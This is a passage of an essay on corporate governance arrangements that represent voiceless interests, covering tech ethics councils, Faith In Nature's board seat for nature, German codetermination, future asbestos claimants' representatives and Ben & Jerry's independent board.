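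The board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking. In April 2025, in a batch of decisions, it criticized Meta for acting hastily, outside its normal procedure and without publishing any assessment of the effect on human rights. It also used its binding power to overrule Meta's decisions to leave up three posts about riots in Britain, but it could only recommend that Meta study the effects of the new rules, which stayed in force. Later that year, after it had already made the change in the United States, Meta asked the board which countries it should leave out if it extended the user-written notes abroad.

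The Oversight Board and Meta can still point to a good record of cooperation. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75 per cent of them. But that percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to the rules on hate speech. It also leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought advice, so the January announcement did not lower it.

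### Publicity and resignation

Smith said he gave Axon's board no power because he had set it up to hear from people sceptical of the police. If it had governing rights, he would have needed to balance them with members more sympathetic to law enforcement. His argument is reasonable, since a company can more easily invite its harshest critics when they have no power over it, and they may notice problems that employees miss or are afraid to raise. The resigning members believed they had influenced Axon for several years. They credited their advice with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media and with the decision on face recognition.

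The same argument also explains why their advice failed when Axon badly wanted to go ahead. None of the three councils could hold back a product, a power that OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee. Each company also largely controls when its advisers hear about a decision. Axon's board often gave advice that nobody had asked for, and ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* reported that Walker wanted Google's council to help set its own agenda. But being free to raise any subject does little to help advisers if they learn about a decision two days before the public does.

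When a company ignores its advisers, their only sanctions are to tell the public and to resign. At Axon, the ethics board's vote and private pleading did not stop the company from announcing the project, but the company halted it within days, as members were leaving. The resignations probably helped, though it is hard to say how much because the public reaction was already hostile. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) described the nine who resigned as well-respected experts. They had also stayed through earlier disagreements, which made it harder to dismiss them as people who always object.

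The former members could publish their report on ION because Axon had already disclosed the project, and they were careful to include only public information about the product. If Axon had kept developing the drone quietly, their confidentiality agreements would have restricted what they could reveal. Advisers may therefore be less able to criticize a risky product publicly when the company conceals it than when the company announces it.

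Another drawback of resigning is that an adviser can do it only once. It also removes the people most likely to object next time, and the company can then choose their successors or appoint none. The nine could afford to resign because most had careers in universities or campaign groups. Someone who relied on the fee, or who thought the next product would be worse, would have more reason to stay.

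### Whom the councils could speak for

Google's council could not claim to represent anyone, because the company had asked its members to speak only for themselves. Axon's board deliberately avoided claiming to represent everyone with a stake in the company's products. About 40 civil rights groups had written to it in April 2018, warning that its work would lack legitimacy unless the people living under the heaviest policing were central to it. Axon had invited members of civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some of them because of the confidentiality agreements. The board tried to make up for this by insisting that the community, not the police, was Axon's real customer. In Pitkin's terms, its members tried to act for people who had never authorised them.

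Meta's Oversight Board has a stronger claim, at least in individual cases. A user can ask it to act, and if it takes the case and agrees, Meta must comply. But users have no say in who sits on the board, and some of the people a post endangers may not use Meta's platforms.

All of these people were alive and could speak for themselves. Civil rights groups could tell Axon's board that it did not represent them, and Google's employees could demand that their company listen to someone else. A council for future generations would have to rely on living sympathisers to apply such pressure, and it could not copy Meta's procedure, which usually requires the affected person to file an appeal.

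## Nature as a company director

In September 2022 Faith In Nature, a family-owned soap and shampoo maker in Manchester, became the first company to appoint nature to its board of directors. A person holds the seat and casts a vote that counts the same as any other director's. Google, Axon and Meta never gave their advisers a vote on the companies' own plans.

The idea began as branding. In *What happens when Nature is given a voice, and a vote*, Simeon Rose (2026) recalls that he and his partner, who both came from advertising, redrew the company's organisation chart with nature above everyone and put the words "nature is the boss" on the boardroom walls. They later read that New Zealand law treats the Whanganui river as a person, with human guardians to speak for it, and wondered whether a company could do the same. Their idea extended Stone's guardianship proposal from the courts to company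 boards.

Two campaigning legal groups, Lawyers for Nature in Britain and the Earth Law Center in the United States, designed the scheme with free help from a commercial law firm. They amended the company's articles of association, its constitution, to create the seat and change the company's objects. According to *Onboarding Nature* (2024), a guide for companies that want to do the same, the new objects clause commits the company to succeed for its shareholders while using its "best endeavours" to benefit nature and limit the harm the company does.

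A company can't make nature a legal person by amending its own articles. A person the company calls a guardian attends the meetings, speaks and votes, though Simeon Rose describes nature itself as the director and the humans as its changing proxies.

The guardian has a budget, access to all company information and the right to consult outside experts. The guardian also decides which matters are "nature-related", and the board cannot make a valid decision on those matters in the guardian's absence. If the board goes against the guardian's advice, it must record "balanced and comprehensive" reasons. Axon's ethics board had no such protection when the company announced the Taser drone. The other directors must also report to the guardian every year. The guardian checks the report before publication and adds a reply that the company does not edit.

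### Who chooses the guardian

The board nominates the guardian, and whoever holds a majority of the voting shares appoints them. At Faith In Nature, that is the family that owns the company. The company pays the guardian as it would any other non-executive director, but does not employ them.

The first guardians came from the two groups that designed the scheme. Brontie Ansell, a law lecturer and co-founder of Lawyers for Nature, served from the start, and Alexandra Pimor of the Earth Law Center joined her for part of the first year. In early 2024 the company added Juliet Rose, a plant scientist at the Eden Project, an environmental charity in Cornwall. Ansell stepped back later that year.

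The Nature Governance Agency's *Nature (as) Director Legal Templates Handbook*, which the Earth Law Center produced from this work, sets out a more independent method, in which a committee of outside experts and charities would nominate the guardian. The company could remove the guardian only after an independent investigation and with the approval of a supermajority of the board or shareholders. At the weakest of the handbook's three levels of commitment, the board chooses and removes the guardian itself.

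Under the UK Companies Act 2006, shareholders can dismiss any director by a simple majority, whatever the articles say. The director is entitled to notice and a chance to object. Faith In Nature has added a duty to give clear reasons, including any disagreement between the guardian and the board. In a 2022 Q&A, the company accepted that it could legally remove nature from the board, but asked what the point would be. Abolishing the seat would mean changing the articles, which normally takes 75 per cent of shareholders' votes. Neither voting threshold would protect the guardian much if the family changed its mind or sold the company.

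### Whom the guardian must serve

When the appointment became public, the University of Essex's *Essex academic helps Faith In Nature become first company to appoint ‘Nature’* (2022) described the guardian as "legally bound to speak on behalf of the natural world". But the guardian is a company director and, like every director, owes duties to the company under the Companies Act. The Act requires directors to consider the environment, but it doesn't let them act for nature instead of the company.

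The objects clause narrows this gap. British law allows a company to adopt purposes beyond its shareholders' benefit, and its directors must then pursue those purposes as well. However, Faith In Nature's clause requires only efforts "commensurate with the size and resources of the Company". A guardian could press the board to accept lower profits for the sake of a forest, but would have trouble finding support in the clause for a change that would bankrupt the company, and might breach their duty by pressing for it.

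The British chapter of *Onboarding Nature*, whose authors include Pimor and a lawyer who advised on the scheme, argues that directors have a lot of room to favour nature because courts ask only whether they honestly thought a decision was in the company's interests, not whether it turned out well. This is probably right for a solvent company, but the same test protects directors who honestly prefer the cheaper option. If the board neglects the objects clause, shareholders can sue in the company's name, but the guardian has no right to go to court for nature.

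Faith In Nature gave its guardian one vote and no veto, but companies can make such a seat stronger. In the guide's Dutch chapter, Tineke Lambooy and colleagues explain that a company in the Netherlands could give nature's director a casting vote, or several votes, as long as the director does not have more votes than all the others combined. The company could also require unanimity, which would in effect give the director a veto. Even then, the director would have to put the company's interest first.

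### What the guardian has changed

Faith In Nature has published three annual reports on the arrangement. In the first year, only two decisions went to a vote. The board unanimously approved a plan to move away from plastic packaging. It also voted 11 to 1 to start farming palm oil in a way meant to protect endangered species nearby, but the project later proved unworkable. The guardian, then Ansell, was in the majority both times, and her vote changed neither result. Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 1 Report* says "maybe you're right" to readers who think the company would have made the same decisions without her.

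The best evidence of a real effect comes from 2024. The company had been funding research by the Sumatran Orangutan Society into less destructive palm oil, and the society proposed a larger and more expensive second phase. Directors feared the resulting oil would be too expensive for the company's own products. According to Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 2 Report*, the guardian agreed to drop the project on condition that the company set aside the same amount for research into alternative oils. The board accepted unanimously. The company did not disclose the sum, but the guardian seems to have secured money that the other directors might have kept for the business.

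The same report says that in the first year the board voted unanimously to abandon its own palm oil project. The earlier report recorded an 11 to 1 vote in favour of it. These may have been separate decisions, but the company counts only two votes in that year. The inconsistency matters more than it would in ordinary publicity because Faith In Nature's own reports are the main record of what the guardian has done.

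In July 2024 the company relaunched its whole range, with some of its best-selling products in recycled aluminium bottles. The guardians had taken part throughout. The company is especially proud of its new suppliers of tea tree oil, shea butter and seaweed, which purchasing staff found without being asked by the guardian or the board. The staff had started asking themselves what nature would say. Simeon Rose dates that question to the company's rebranding, before there was a guardian, so the appointment may not have given them the habit. If it did, it may have done more good that way than through any vote.

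The board held no votes in the third year. Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 3 Report* describes the company as absorbed in moving to a larger factory to meet demand. The company trained senior staff in nature policy, commissioned an ecological survey of the site and sowed a small wildflower meadow. Juliet Rose, by then the main guardian, pointed out that greater sales capacity would also mean greater impacts. The move was probably the period's most consequential decision for the environment, and the company had listed it among the matters the board settles by discussion. The reports don't show whether a guardian ever argued against it.

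The company says it would "absolutely not" have achieved as much that year without nature on its board. Nobody can check this without a similar company to compare it with. Researchers at the University of Sydney have been studying the board since the first year, but they had not published their findings when the third report appeared.

The information the guardian receives has changed more visibly. At first the guardians attended a monthly board meeting of about three hours. After six months the company found this too slow and added a second monthly meeting on nature-related matters. The board now meets quarterly and the nature meeting is every fortnight, so the guardian hears about most plans well before a vote.

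### House of Hackney, FutureEverything and others

House of Hackney, a British maker of luxury wallpaper and furnishings, was the second company to adopt the scheme. Its objects clause also requires directors to have "due regard for the interests of Future Generations", which makes it one of the few companies to have written unborn people into its constitution. Ansell, who had helped to design the guardian role, held it there and at Faith In Nature, the first company to create it, according to an interview published by the law firm Gowling WLG. *Onboarding Nature* praises House of Hackney's supply-chain reviews and its founders' commitment, but does not identify any decision that the guardian changed.

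FutureEverything, an arts organisation in Manchester, worked out its own version with a group of lawyers, artists, technologists, funders and holders of Indigenous knowledge. It has since published *Nature Representation Pathways*, in which Lawyers for Nature advises community interest companies on doing the same. According to the guide, members can reverse most such reforms with only a simple majority, though some require 75 per cent. An organisation can raise the threshold to 95 per cent or unanimity, but Lawyers for Nature advises caution because the first version of the role may well need adjusting.

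Faith In Nature counts about 25 organisations that use some version of its scheme, in Britain, Belgium, the United States and Australia. They include river trusts, volunteer groups, funds and public bodies, so only some are businesses with investors. *The Rise of Nature in Governance* (Hes, 2026) lists 72 organisations, but its preliminary list also includes those that treat nature as an adviser, a shareholder or simply an inspiration.

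At Hub Culture, a technology company incorporated in Bermuda, every director instead signs an agreement to act as a proxy for the Atlantic Ocean, and outside ocean experts advise them. This avoids having a lone guardian whom the other directors can outvote, but it also leaves no director specifically responsible for the ocean. Juliet Rose thinks sharing the role this way is a mistake. She accepts that all directors should learn about nature, but argues that the discussion changes when one person has the job of speaking for it, because the others find it harder to forget nature or simplify it.

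### Whose view the guardian gives

An obvious objection is that the guardian gives their own opinion and calls it nature's. The replies in the annual reports are open to this criticism because the guardians sign them "Nature", with their own names underneath. In the first, Ansell called the project, which she had helped to design, "an overwhelming success". She also listed the company's failings, including its continued use of plastic.

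Faith In Nature partly accepts the objection. Its *Who speaks for Nature?* (2024) acknowledges that whoever holds the post "sets the entire tone", so lawyers will make it legalistic and poets poetic. The company's answer is to change guardians over time and have each draw on a wide network of experts. It originally planned to limit guardians to about two years and support them with a larger panel, which it called a "hive-mind". By the third report the panel did not exist, and the company was discussing a longer term for Juliet Rose. It reasoned, sensibly, that long-term plans need continuity, but this weakens its original answer.

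Danielle Celermajer, who leads the Sydney research, defends the seat on grounds of justice. In Faith In Nature's *Studying the effects of Nature on the Board*, she asks readers to imagine men deciding what women's interests are and how far to recognise them. She argues that nobody would call this justice for women, yet people treat nature this way all the time. The comparison is a good argument against ignoring nature, but it does not justify having a human guardian speak for it. The remedy for women was to let them speak and vote for themselves, whereas human beings on Faith In Nature's board still decide what nature's interests are.

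A more modest defence, which philosophers also make for proxies of future people, is that some basic interests are clear enough for someone else to represent. A plant scientist can tell a board that a supplier is destroying habitat, and other scientists can check whether she is right.

Here too the defence is weaker for trade-offs, such as the one over palm oil. Oil palms have displaced much rainforest, but the company says that sunflowers would need 16 times as much land to produce as much oil. One honest guardian might vote to farm palm more carefully, while another might reject the crop altogether. Each would be judging for themselves which risk to run, and nature could not correct either of them. The guardian's vote is therefore best understood as that of an independent director with relevant expertise and a duty to raise one subject.

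### When one vote decides

Suppose a board has five members, one of whom is nature's guardian, and decides by simple majority. The other four vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. Those four can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways.

| Other directors in favour | Ways this can happen | Does the guardian's vote decide? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No |
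| 1 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 1 | No |

The guardian's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 37.5 per cent. In every other case at least three of the four agree, and three votes are a majority. If the four always vote as a bloc, the guardian's vote never decides the outcome.

Assuming even odds overstates how often the guardian's vote decides the outcome. Directors often share a background and hear the same briefing from the chief executive, and most proposals reach a board because management wants them. If each of the four other directors has an 80 per cent chance of voting in favour, still independently, the chance of a two-two split drops to about 15 per cent. A single vote is also less likely to be decisive on a larger board. Faith In Nature expected nature to be its 11th voting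 director, and with ten others voting at even odds, nature's vote would decide the outcome about 25 per cent of the time.

The calculation leaves out persuasion and bargaining. The representatives in Kochi got most of their results through persuasion, and the guardian who obtained the research money in 2024 did so in a unanimous vote, where no single vote was decisive. But a guardian who can only persuade and bargain depends on colleagues being willing to listen, and Faith In Nature's directors had chosen to have a guardian.

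### Workers on German boards

Germany has the best evidence on directors who represent someone other than shareholders. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Under the Codetermination Act of 1976, workers' representatives hold half the supervisory board seats in any company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, or ten of 20 seats in the largest companies.

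Workers have as many seats as shareholders but less power. The board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair. If no candidate gets one, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the workers' representatives choose only the deputy. When a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair casts an extra vote. Shareholders' representatives can therefore win every time if they vote together. Germany's constitutional court upheld the Act in 1979 partly because it left them this advantage.

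In companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers generally get a third of the board seats. Their representatives can be powerful if they vote together and the other directors are divided. On a board of nine, three workers' representatives who vote together would decide the outcome in 50 of 64 cases (78 per cent) if the other six voted independently at even odds, but in none if those six also voted together.

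The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in German law to study the effects of giving workers a third of the seats on a company's supervisory board. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to do this. The reform exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the reform were otherwise much alike, so the economists could compare them in later years. They also looked at limited liability companies founded at the same times, whose rules had not changed, to check that the founding date itself was not causing any differences.

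*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) tested a standard prediction in economics that owners will invest less if workers gain the power to claim part of the return. It found instead that companies with workers on the board had more capital, both in total and per worker. These companies also outsourced less and employed a somewhat larger share of skilled staff. But they did not pay higher wages than comparable companies or share more of their profits with workers, and there was no clear effect on profitability.

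These results come mostly from small companies where workers had a third of the seats, so they do not settle what equal representation does. In an older study, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31 per cent discount on the stock market compared with those where workers had a third of the seats. This could mean that equal representation costs shareholders money, but the companies with it are also larger, and Gorton and Schmid had no reform they could use to separate the two effects.

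In a later review, Jäger, Schoefer and Noy conclude that board seats and similar rights have at most small positive effects for workers and companies. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. Another is that workers in these countries already have influence through unions and informal consultation, so a board seat adds little.

Nature's guardian is in a much weaker position than German workers' representatives. Workers elect their representatives, who usually join the board as a group with union backing, and can recall them by a three-quarters vote of the electorate. Workers can also strike or leave. Nature can't elect a guardian, complain about one or withdraw its labour, and at Faith In Nature the shareholders appoint and remove the guardian. German worker representatives did not raise wages even with a third of the board seats and voters who knew what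 they wanted, so a single guardian is unlikely to shift much money away from a company's owners against their will. The German findings on investment are more encouraging. They suggest that a minority on a board may influence what a company builds and buys even when it cannot change how the profits are divided.

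## Court-appointed representatives of future asbestos victims

American bankruptcy law gives future asbestos victims a much stronger position than nature has at Faith In Nature. A bankrupt asbestos company that wants lasting protection from lawsuits must accept a court-appointed "future claimants' representative" for people who have breathed its fibres but not yet fallen ill. In practice, these people rank with the company's creditors, who come ahead of shareholders in bankruptcy.

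Unlike the unborn, most future asbestos victims are alive when the court appoints their representative. But many do not know that they breathed the dust, and none can know whether it will make them ill, so they have no reason to hire a lawyer.

### The Johns-Manville bankruptcy

The Johns-Manville Corporation was once the dominant American producer of asbestos, a mineral fibre used in insulation and fireproofing. Asbestos dust can cause asbestosis, a chronic lung disease, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These diseases often take decades to appear. The number of lawsuits against Manville rose from 5,087 at the end of 1980 to about 9,300 at the end of 1981. Consultants told the company to expect about 45,000 more, which would cost $1.8 billion at its estimate of $40,000 a case. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, although the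 rest of its business seemed healthy.

Burton Lifland, the bankruptcy judge in New York, had to decide whether people who were not yet ill had any place in the case. He concluded in *In Re Johns-Manville Corp* (1984) that they were its central concern. If the company settled only with present victims, new lawsuits would keep arriving, and it might go bankrupt repeatedly, with less to pay out each time. Manville and its other creditors therefore needed a settlement that covered future victims too.

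Nobody already in court could be relied on to negotiate for future victims. The official committee of asbestos victims consisted almost entirely of lawyers for people who were already ill, and these lawyers would take a share of whatever their clients received. They had at first insisted on representing only those clients, then offered to represent future victims too once someone proposed a separate representative. Manville also claimed to care about future victims, but Lifland called its advocacy "skewed and less than robust".

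Keene, another asbestos company, asked for an independent representative, presumably because it did not want to pay Manville's share of future damages. Lifland granted the request, writing that the court had to fill an "empty chair".

The judge considered appointing a guardian *ad litem*, whose decisions would have bound future victims. According to *In re Imerys Talc America, Inc* (Krause, 2022), a later appeals court opinion on such representatives, the court instead gave the representative the powers of a creditors' committee. The representative could take part in negotiations and object to a plan, but could not sign away anyone's rights. The court appointed Leon Silverman, a New York litigator, to the role.

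While Silverman and the company were negotiating, a shareholders' committee sued to force a meeting at which investors could replace the directors, and Lifland blocked it. The resulting plan gave a trust for asbestos victims insurance money, company notes and a right to up to a fifth of Manville's annual profits for as long as victims needed it. The trust also received half of the common stock, plus preferred shares that could raise its stake to 80 per cent. Casemine's *Establishing Trust Mechanisms in Bankruptcy* notes that every class of creditors and investors except the common shareholders accepted the plan. Lifland confirmed it over their objection in December 1986.

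Present victims helped Silverman defeat the investors, since they wanted much of the same money and had their own lawyers and votes. Still, future victims got a claim on most of a large industrial company, and no advisory council or nature guardian has obtained anything close to that.

### How the trust ran short

The trust opened in 1988 and initially paid claims in full. By March 1990 it had received about 150,000 claims, although Manville's consultants had called 120,000 a "very definitive upper bound" on future lawsuits. The trust had almost run out of cash, and a federal judge suspended most payments. Manville agreed to contribute up to $520 million more. When regular payments resumed in 1995, the trust paid 10 per cent of a claim's value. By 2001 more than half a million people had filed claims, and that year the trust cut payments to 5 per cent.

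The plan obtained a great deal of money for victims as a whole but did little to divide it fairly between those who fell ill early and those who fell ill late. People whose claims the trust settled in its first two years received many times as much as people who developed the same disease a decade later.

Most asbestos trusts now try to prevent this by paying everyone the same percentage of their claim's value. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023), which pays people harmed by another manufacturer's products, cut its percentage from 8 to 7 in June 2023, reducing the payment on a $100,000 claim from $8,000 to $7,000. Its website still lists the rate as 7 per cent. Many victims worked with more than one company's products, so they can often claim from several trusts, and a single payment may be only part of what they receive.

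Paying only a percentage of each claim leaves money for later claimants. Suppose a trust has $70 million, earns no interest and expects 10,000 claims of $100,000 each. If it paid claims in full, the first 700 claimants would use up the money. If it paid 7 per cent, all 10,000 would receive $7,000 each.

Suppose the true number is 20,000, and the trust discovers this only after paying 5,000 people at the original rate. It has $35 million left for the other 15,000, who get about $2,333 each. With an accurate forecast, everyone would have received $3,500. A forecast that is too low therefore mostly hurts people who fall ill late.

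A future claimants' representative therefore has reason to press for cautious forecasts and low early payments, while lawyers for present victims have reason to want the opposite. Before cutting the Celotex percentage, the trustee consulted both the legal representative and an advisory committee. This advisory role can last for decades. Lexis Legal News' *Johns-Manville Trust, Trustees Suggest Replacement For Representative Who Resigned* reports that Manville's representative retired after 29 years and that the trust and its trustees proposed his longtime colleague as his successor. The successor would have to question the decisions of the trust and trustees who proposed him or her.

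### Section 524(g)

In 1994 Congress turned the Manville arrangement into a general procedure by adding section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. A company with asbestos liabilities can set up a trust to pay present and future victims, and in return the court issues a "channelling injunction", which bars victims from suing the reorganised company and directs them to the trust. The injunction can also protect certain others, such as insurers and former owners, against claims that derive from the company's liability.

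Several conditions protect future victims:

- The court must appoint a legal representative for them, or the injunction will not be valid against them.
- The judge must find the injunction fair and equitable to them, given what the company and others are contributing to the trust.
- There must be reasonable assurance that the trust will be able to pay present and future claims of a similar kind in much the same way.
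- The trust must own a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a subsidiary, or be entitled to take one if specified events occur.
- At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan.

The company's need for the injunction gives the representative leverage. Investors and lenders are wary of a business that might face thousands of new lawsuits in 20 years, and the company can't lawfully remove that threat without a representative for future victims. Google, by contrast, could dissolve its external council and carry on as before.

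Section 524(g) requires the court to appoint a representative for future victims, but a judge can approve a plan over the representative's objection. The plan will bind future victims even though they cannot vote on it. Present victims can vote it down, so a company in a hurry has a reason to offer them more than it offers future victims.

### Why one lawyer cannot serve both groups

Some companies tried to settle future asbestos claims without going bankrupt. They used class actions, in which a few people and their lawyers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Supreme Court rejected two such settlements, largely because the same representatives had acted for people with conflicting interests.

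*Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement between 20 companies and a class that included people who were ill and people who had only been exposed to asbestos. The class's lawyers negotiated it while also settling the claims of thousands of their existing clients. The settlement set a schedule of payments that would not rise with inflation, and it allowed only a small number of claimants each year to leave the scheme and sue.

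Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained that sick people want generous payments at once, while healthy people who may become ill want the fund to last and keep its value. Nobody at the negotiations had represented only the healthy people. She also doubted that any public notice could give them a real choice about staying in the class, since many did not know of their exposure or could not judge what it might do to them.

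*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion that class members could not opt out of. Some of the lawyers who negotiated it had separate deals for their current clients that depended partly on its success, so they had a strong reason to accept whatever terms they could get for the class. Justice David Souter wrote that present and future claimants needed separate representation. He also objected that insurers would provide nearly all the money. Fibreboard would have contributed only $500,000 of its own, leaving its shareholders with almost all of its net worth of about $235 million.

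The two decisions required anyone speaking for future victims to have no present clients to favour. Avoiding that conflict is the main reason for having a separate representative in bankruptcy. Krause adds that present and future victims differ even over fraud. Present victims have little to lose if the trust pays a few bogus claims, because it will probably still have money when their turn comes. They may therefore prefer quick, lenient checks, while future victims need strict ones.

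### A representative chosen by the company

Giving future victims their own representative does not make that person independent of the company. Usually, a company that expects to file for bankruptcy finds a representative months beforehand, pays for the representative's work and negotiates a plan with them. After filing, it asks the judge to appoint the same person.

Imerys Talc America, which mined and processed talc, chose a representative for future claimants before it filed for bankruptcy in February 2019, when more than 14,000 people were suing it. In late 2018 it hired James Patton, a lawyer at Young Conaway with decades of experience in such cases. His contract required the company to pay his fees but stated that he owed loyalty only to future claimants. After the filing, the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies in the region, argued that the judge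 should give no deference to the company's nominee and should consider other candidates. The judge appointed Patton.

Insurers who would have to help fund the trust appealed, arguing that Patton had a conflict of interest because Young Conaway had represented two of them in another asbestos dispute. The appeal allowed the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, to rule on who may hold the job. Jones Day's *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Appointment of Future Claims Representatives* (2022) notes that no federal appeals court had settled this before.

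Many bankruptcy courts had required only that the representative be a "disinterested person", roughly someone with no financial stake in the company or adverse interest in the case. Judge Cheryl Krause thought this standard suited accountants and other neutral professionals but was too weak for an advocate. The Third Circuit held that a representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to future claimants, and be able to argue effectively for them. It compared the representative to a one-member creditors' committee, which owes fiduciary duties to the people it represents and not to the court or the company.

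Patton met this standard. He had never worked on the insurers' earlier case, his firm had put up an internal barrier between the two matters, and the insurers had agreed in advance that the firm could take work of this kind. The court declined to make every technical conflict an automatic disqualification. It also let each bankruptcy judge decide how to find and compare candidates, so a judge may still begin with the company's choice.

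The standard therefore addresses divided loyalties between clients better than the incentives of people who do this work repeatedly. Patton was already the representative for six trusts, and Krause cites a 2010 survey of 29 large trusts and proposed trusts in which seven people each served two or more. Experience is valuable in such a technical field, but if companies propose the candidates, someone who hopes for another appointment has reason to avoid a reputation for being impossible to deal with. Even without any dishonesty, a company can pass over the most combative candidates without a judge ever seeing their names.

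It is also unclear who would challenge a bad choice of representative. The Third Circuit ruled that four of the six insurers could not appeal because the alleged conflict did not affect them, and it suspected that they were raising it only to delay the plan. The ruling was probably sensible, since insurers want to pay future victims less. Krause reasoned that outsiders had less need to protect future claimants because the bankruptcy judge had to do so. In this case, the bankruptcy judge was the first to notice the possible conflict, and she demanded more information. Future claimants depend heavily on one judge's attention, whereas an attorney general can intervene to protect a charity.

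### Johnson & Johnson's talc cases

Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Johnson's Baby Powder, tried to use section 524(g) without filing for bankruptcy itself. Tens of thousands of people claimed that its talc contained asbestos and had given them cancer, which the company denies. Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law that lets one company split into several, placed the talc liabilities in a subsidiary with no real business and had that subsidiary file. Courts in New Jersey dismissed two such cases in 2023. In September 2024 a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Houston, offering about $9 billion to people with ovarian and other gynaecological cancers.

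Randi Ellis had been the future claimants' representative in the New Jersey cases and took part in the talks that continued after the second dismissal. ElevenFlo, a site that tracks bankruptcies, reports that Red River disclosed paying her $638,810.60 for work she did before it filed. Red River proposed a rate of $1,250 an hour from then on, and the court appointed her.

Despite the payments, Ellis objected in early February 2025 that the plan gave no "reasonable assurance" of treating present and future claimants substantially alike, as Law360's *FCR, Others Object To Reorganization Plan Of J&J’s Latest Debtor* (2025) reported. Red River amended the plan the day before the trial to address some of the objections. By the trial, Ellis supported the plan apart from one limited objection, but she reminded Judge Christopher Lopez that his ruling would bind women who did not yet know they had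 cancer, and that trusts had run out of money for such people before.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Lopez of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the plan and dismissed the case, *In re Red River Talc LLC*, for reasons that had little to do with future claimants. He found that the plan released claims against other companies without the victims' consent, and that its injunction improperly covered hundreds of retailers. He also found the vote unreliable. Red River's first count showed about 70 per cent in favour, short of the 75 per cent it needed. Support reached 83 per cent after one law firm reversed more than 11,000 votes that another firm had cast against the plan for the same clients. Lopez found that at least half of the more than 90,000 votes could not count, mostly because lawyers had voted for clients without proper authority.

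The ruling shows how much more a court can check when the people represented can answer. Lopez could read the contracts between lawyers and living clients, see how many days they had been given to reply, and throw out votes the clients had not authorised. He had no comparable way to find out whether future patients would have approved of Ellis's decision to support the plan.

Ellis asked Lopez to reconsider, arguing that the dismissal would make it harder for people who fall ill years from now to recover anything. He refused on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would go back to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts. The remaining dispute in Houston was over millions of dollars in legal fees, and Lopez agreed in September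 to resume considering them.

The company had paid the representative, who ended up defending its plan. That may be a reason to doubt her loyalty, though a loyal advocate might well have done the same. A trust would have reserved money for future patients, whereas without one they must each sue a company that has won most of its talc trials. But Johnson & Johnson is very large and solvent, so future patients with strong cases might do better in front of a jury. Ellis's February objection is evidence that she was bargaining for them, but it cannot show whether she bargained hard enough. The people who could eventually complain may not be diagnosed for decades.

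### Money after the harm

A future claimants' representative is appointed too late to prevent the injuries. Lifland defined Manville's future claimants as people exposed to its asbestos by the day it filed for bankruptcy. Silverman could argue about how much money they would receive, but he could not have kept asbestos out of the shipyards and factories where they had breathed it. Someone would have had to do that several decades earlier, with access to the company's medical information and the power to hold back its products. Many victims alleged that Manville knew of the dangers then and did not tell its workers.

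The prospect of paying future victims is a weak deterrent when the diseases take 30 years to appear, because by then the executives who approved the asbestos sales may have retired and the investors who collected the dividends may have sold their shares. Manville's shareholders in 1986 lost most of their stake partly because of decisions made before many of them had invested.

Compensation is also limited by what the company and its insurers can pay. Because the Manville victims ranked ahead of shareholders, they received most of the company, but it was worth far less than the damage it had done.

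## Ben & Jerry's independent board against its parent company

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker, got its powers from a contract, not from a statute like the one that requires a representative for future asbestos victims. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to entrust the social mission and the brand to a board on which it had little say. The arrangement worked fairly quietly for about 20 years. Then the directors and the parent company fell out over Israel, and by late January 2026 no independent directors were left.

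The board protected a mission, written into the company's charter, of reducing poverty, injustice and environmental damage. It had no special duty to future people, and the people the mission was meant to help had no say over who sat on the board.

### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. Unilever bought the company for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement, which Cohen later submitted to a court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), created a board of 11. Seven were independent directors, drawn at first from the existing board. The firm Meadowbrook Lane named two others, Unilever named one, and the chief executive took the last seat.

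Directors served one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Each year the independent directors chose the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. No one else held a special share, so without this promise Unilever could have dismissed the directors, as Faith In Nature's owners can dismiss nature's guardian.

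The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, but its power to block decisions came from its role in protecting the brand. A majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that this would damage the essentials of the brand. For the mission, the agreement only required the board and the chief executive to work together. Unilever controlled finance, operations and anything else not assigned to the board. It had final authority over the annual business plan, and it could hire or fire the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

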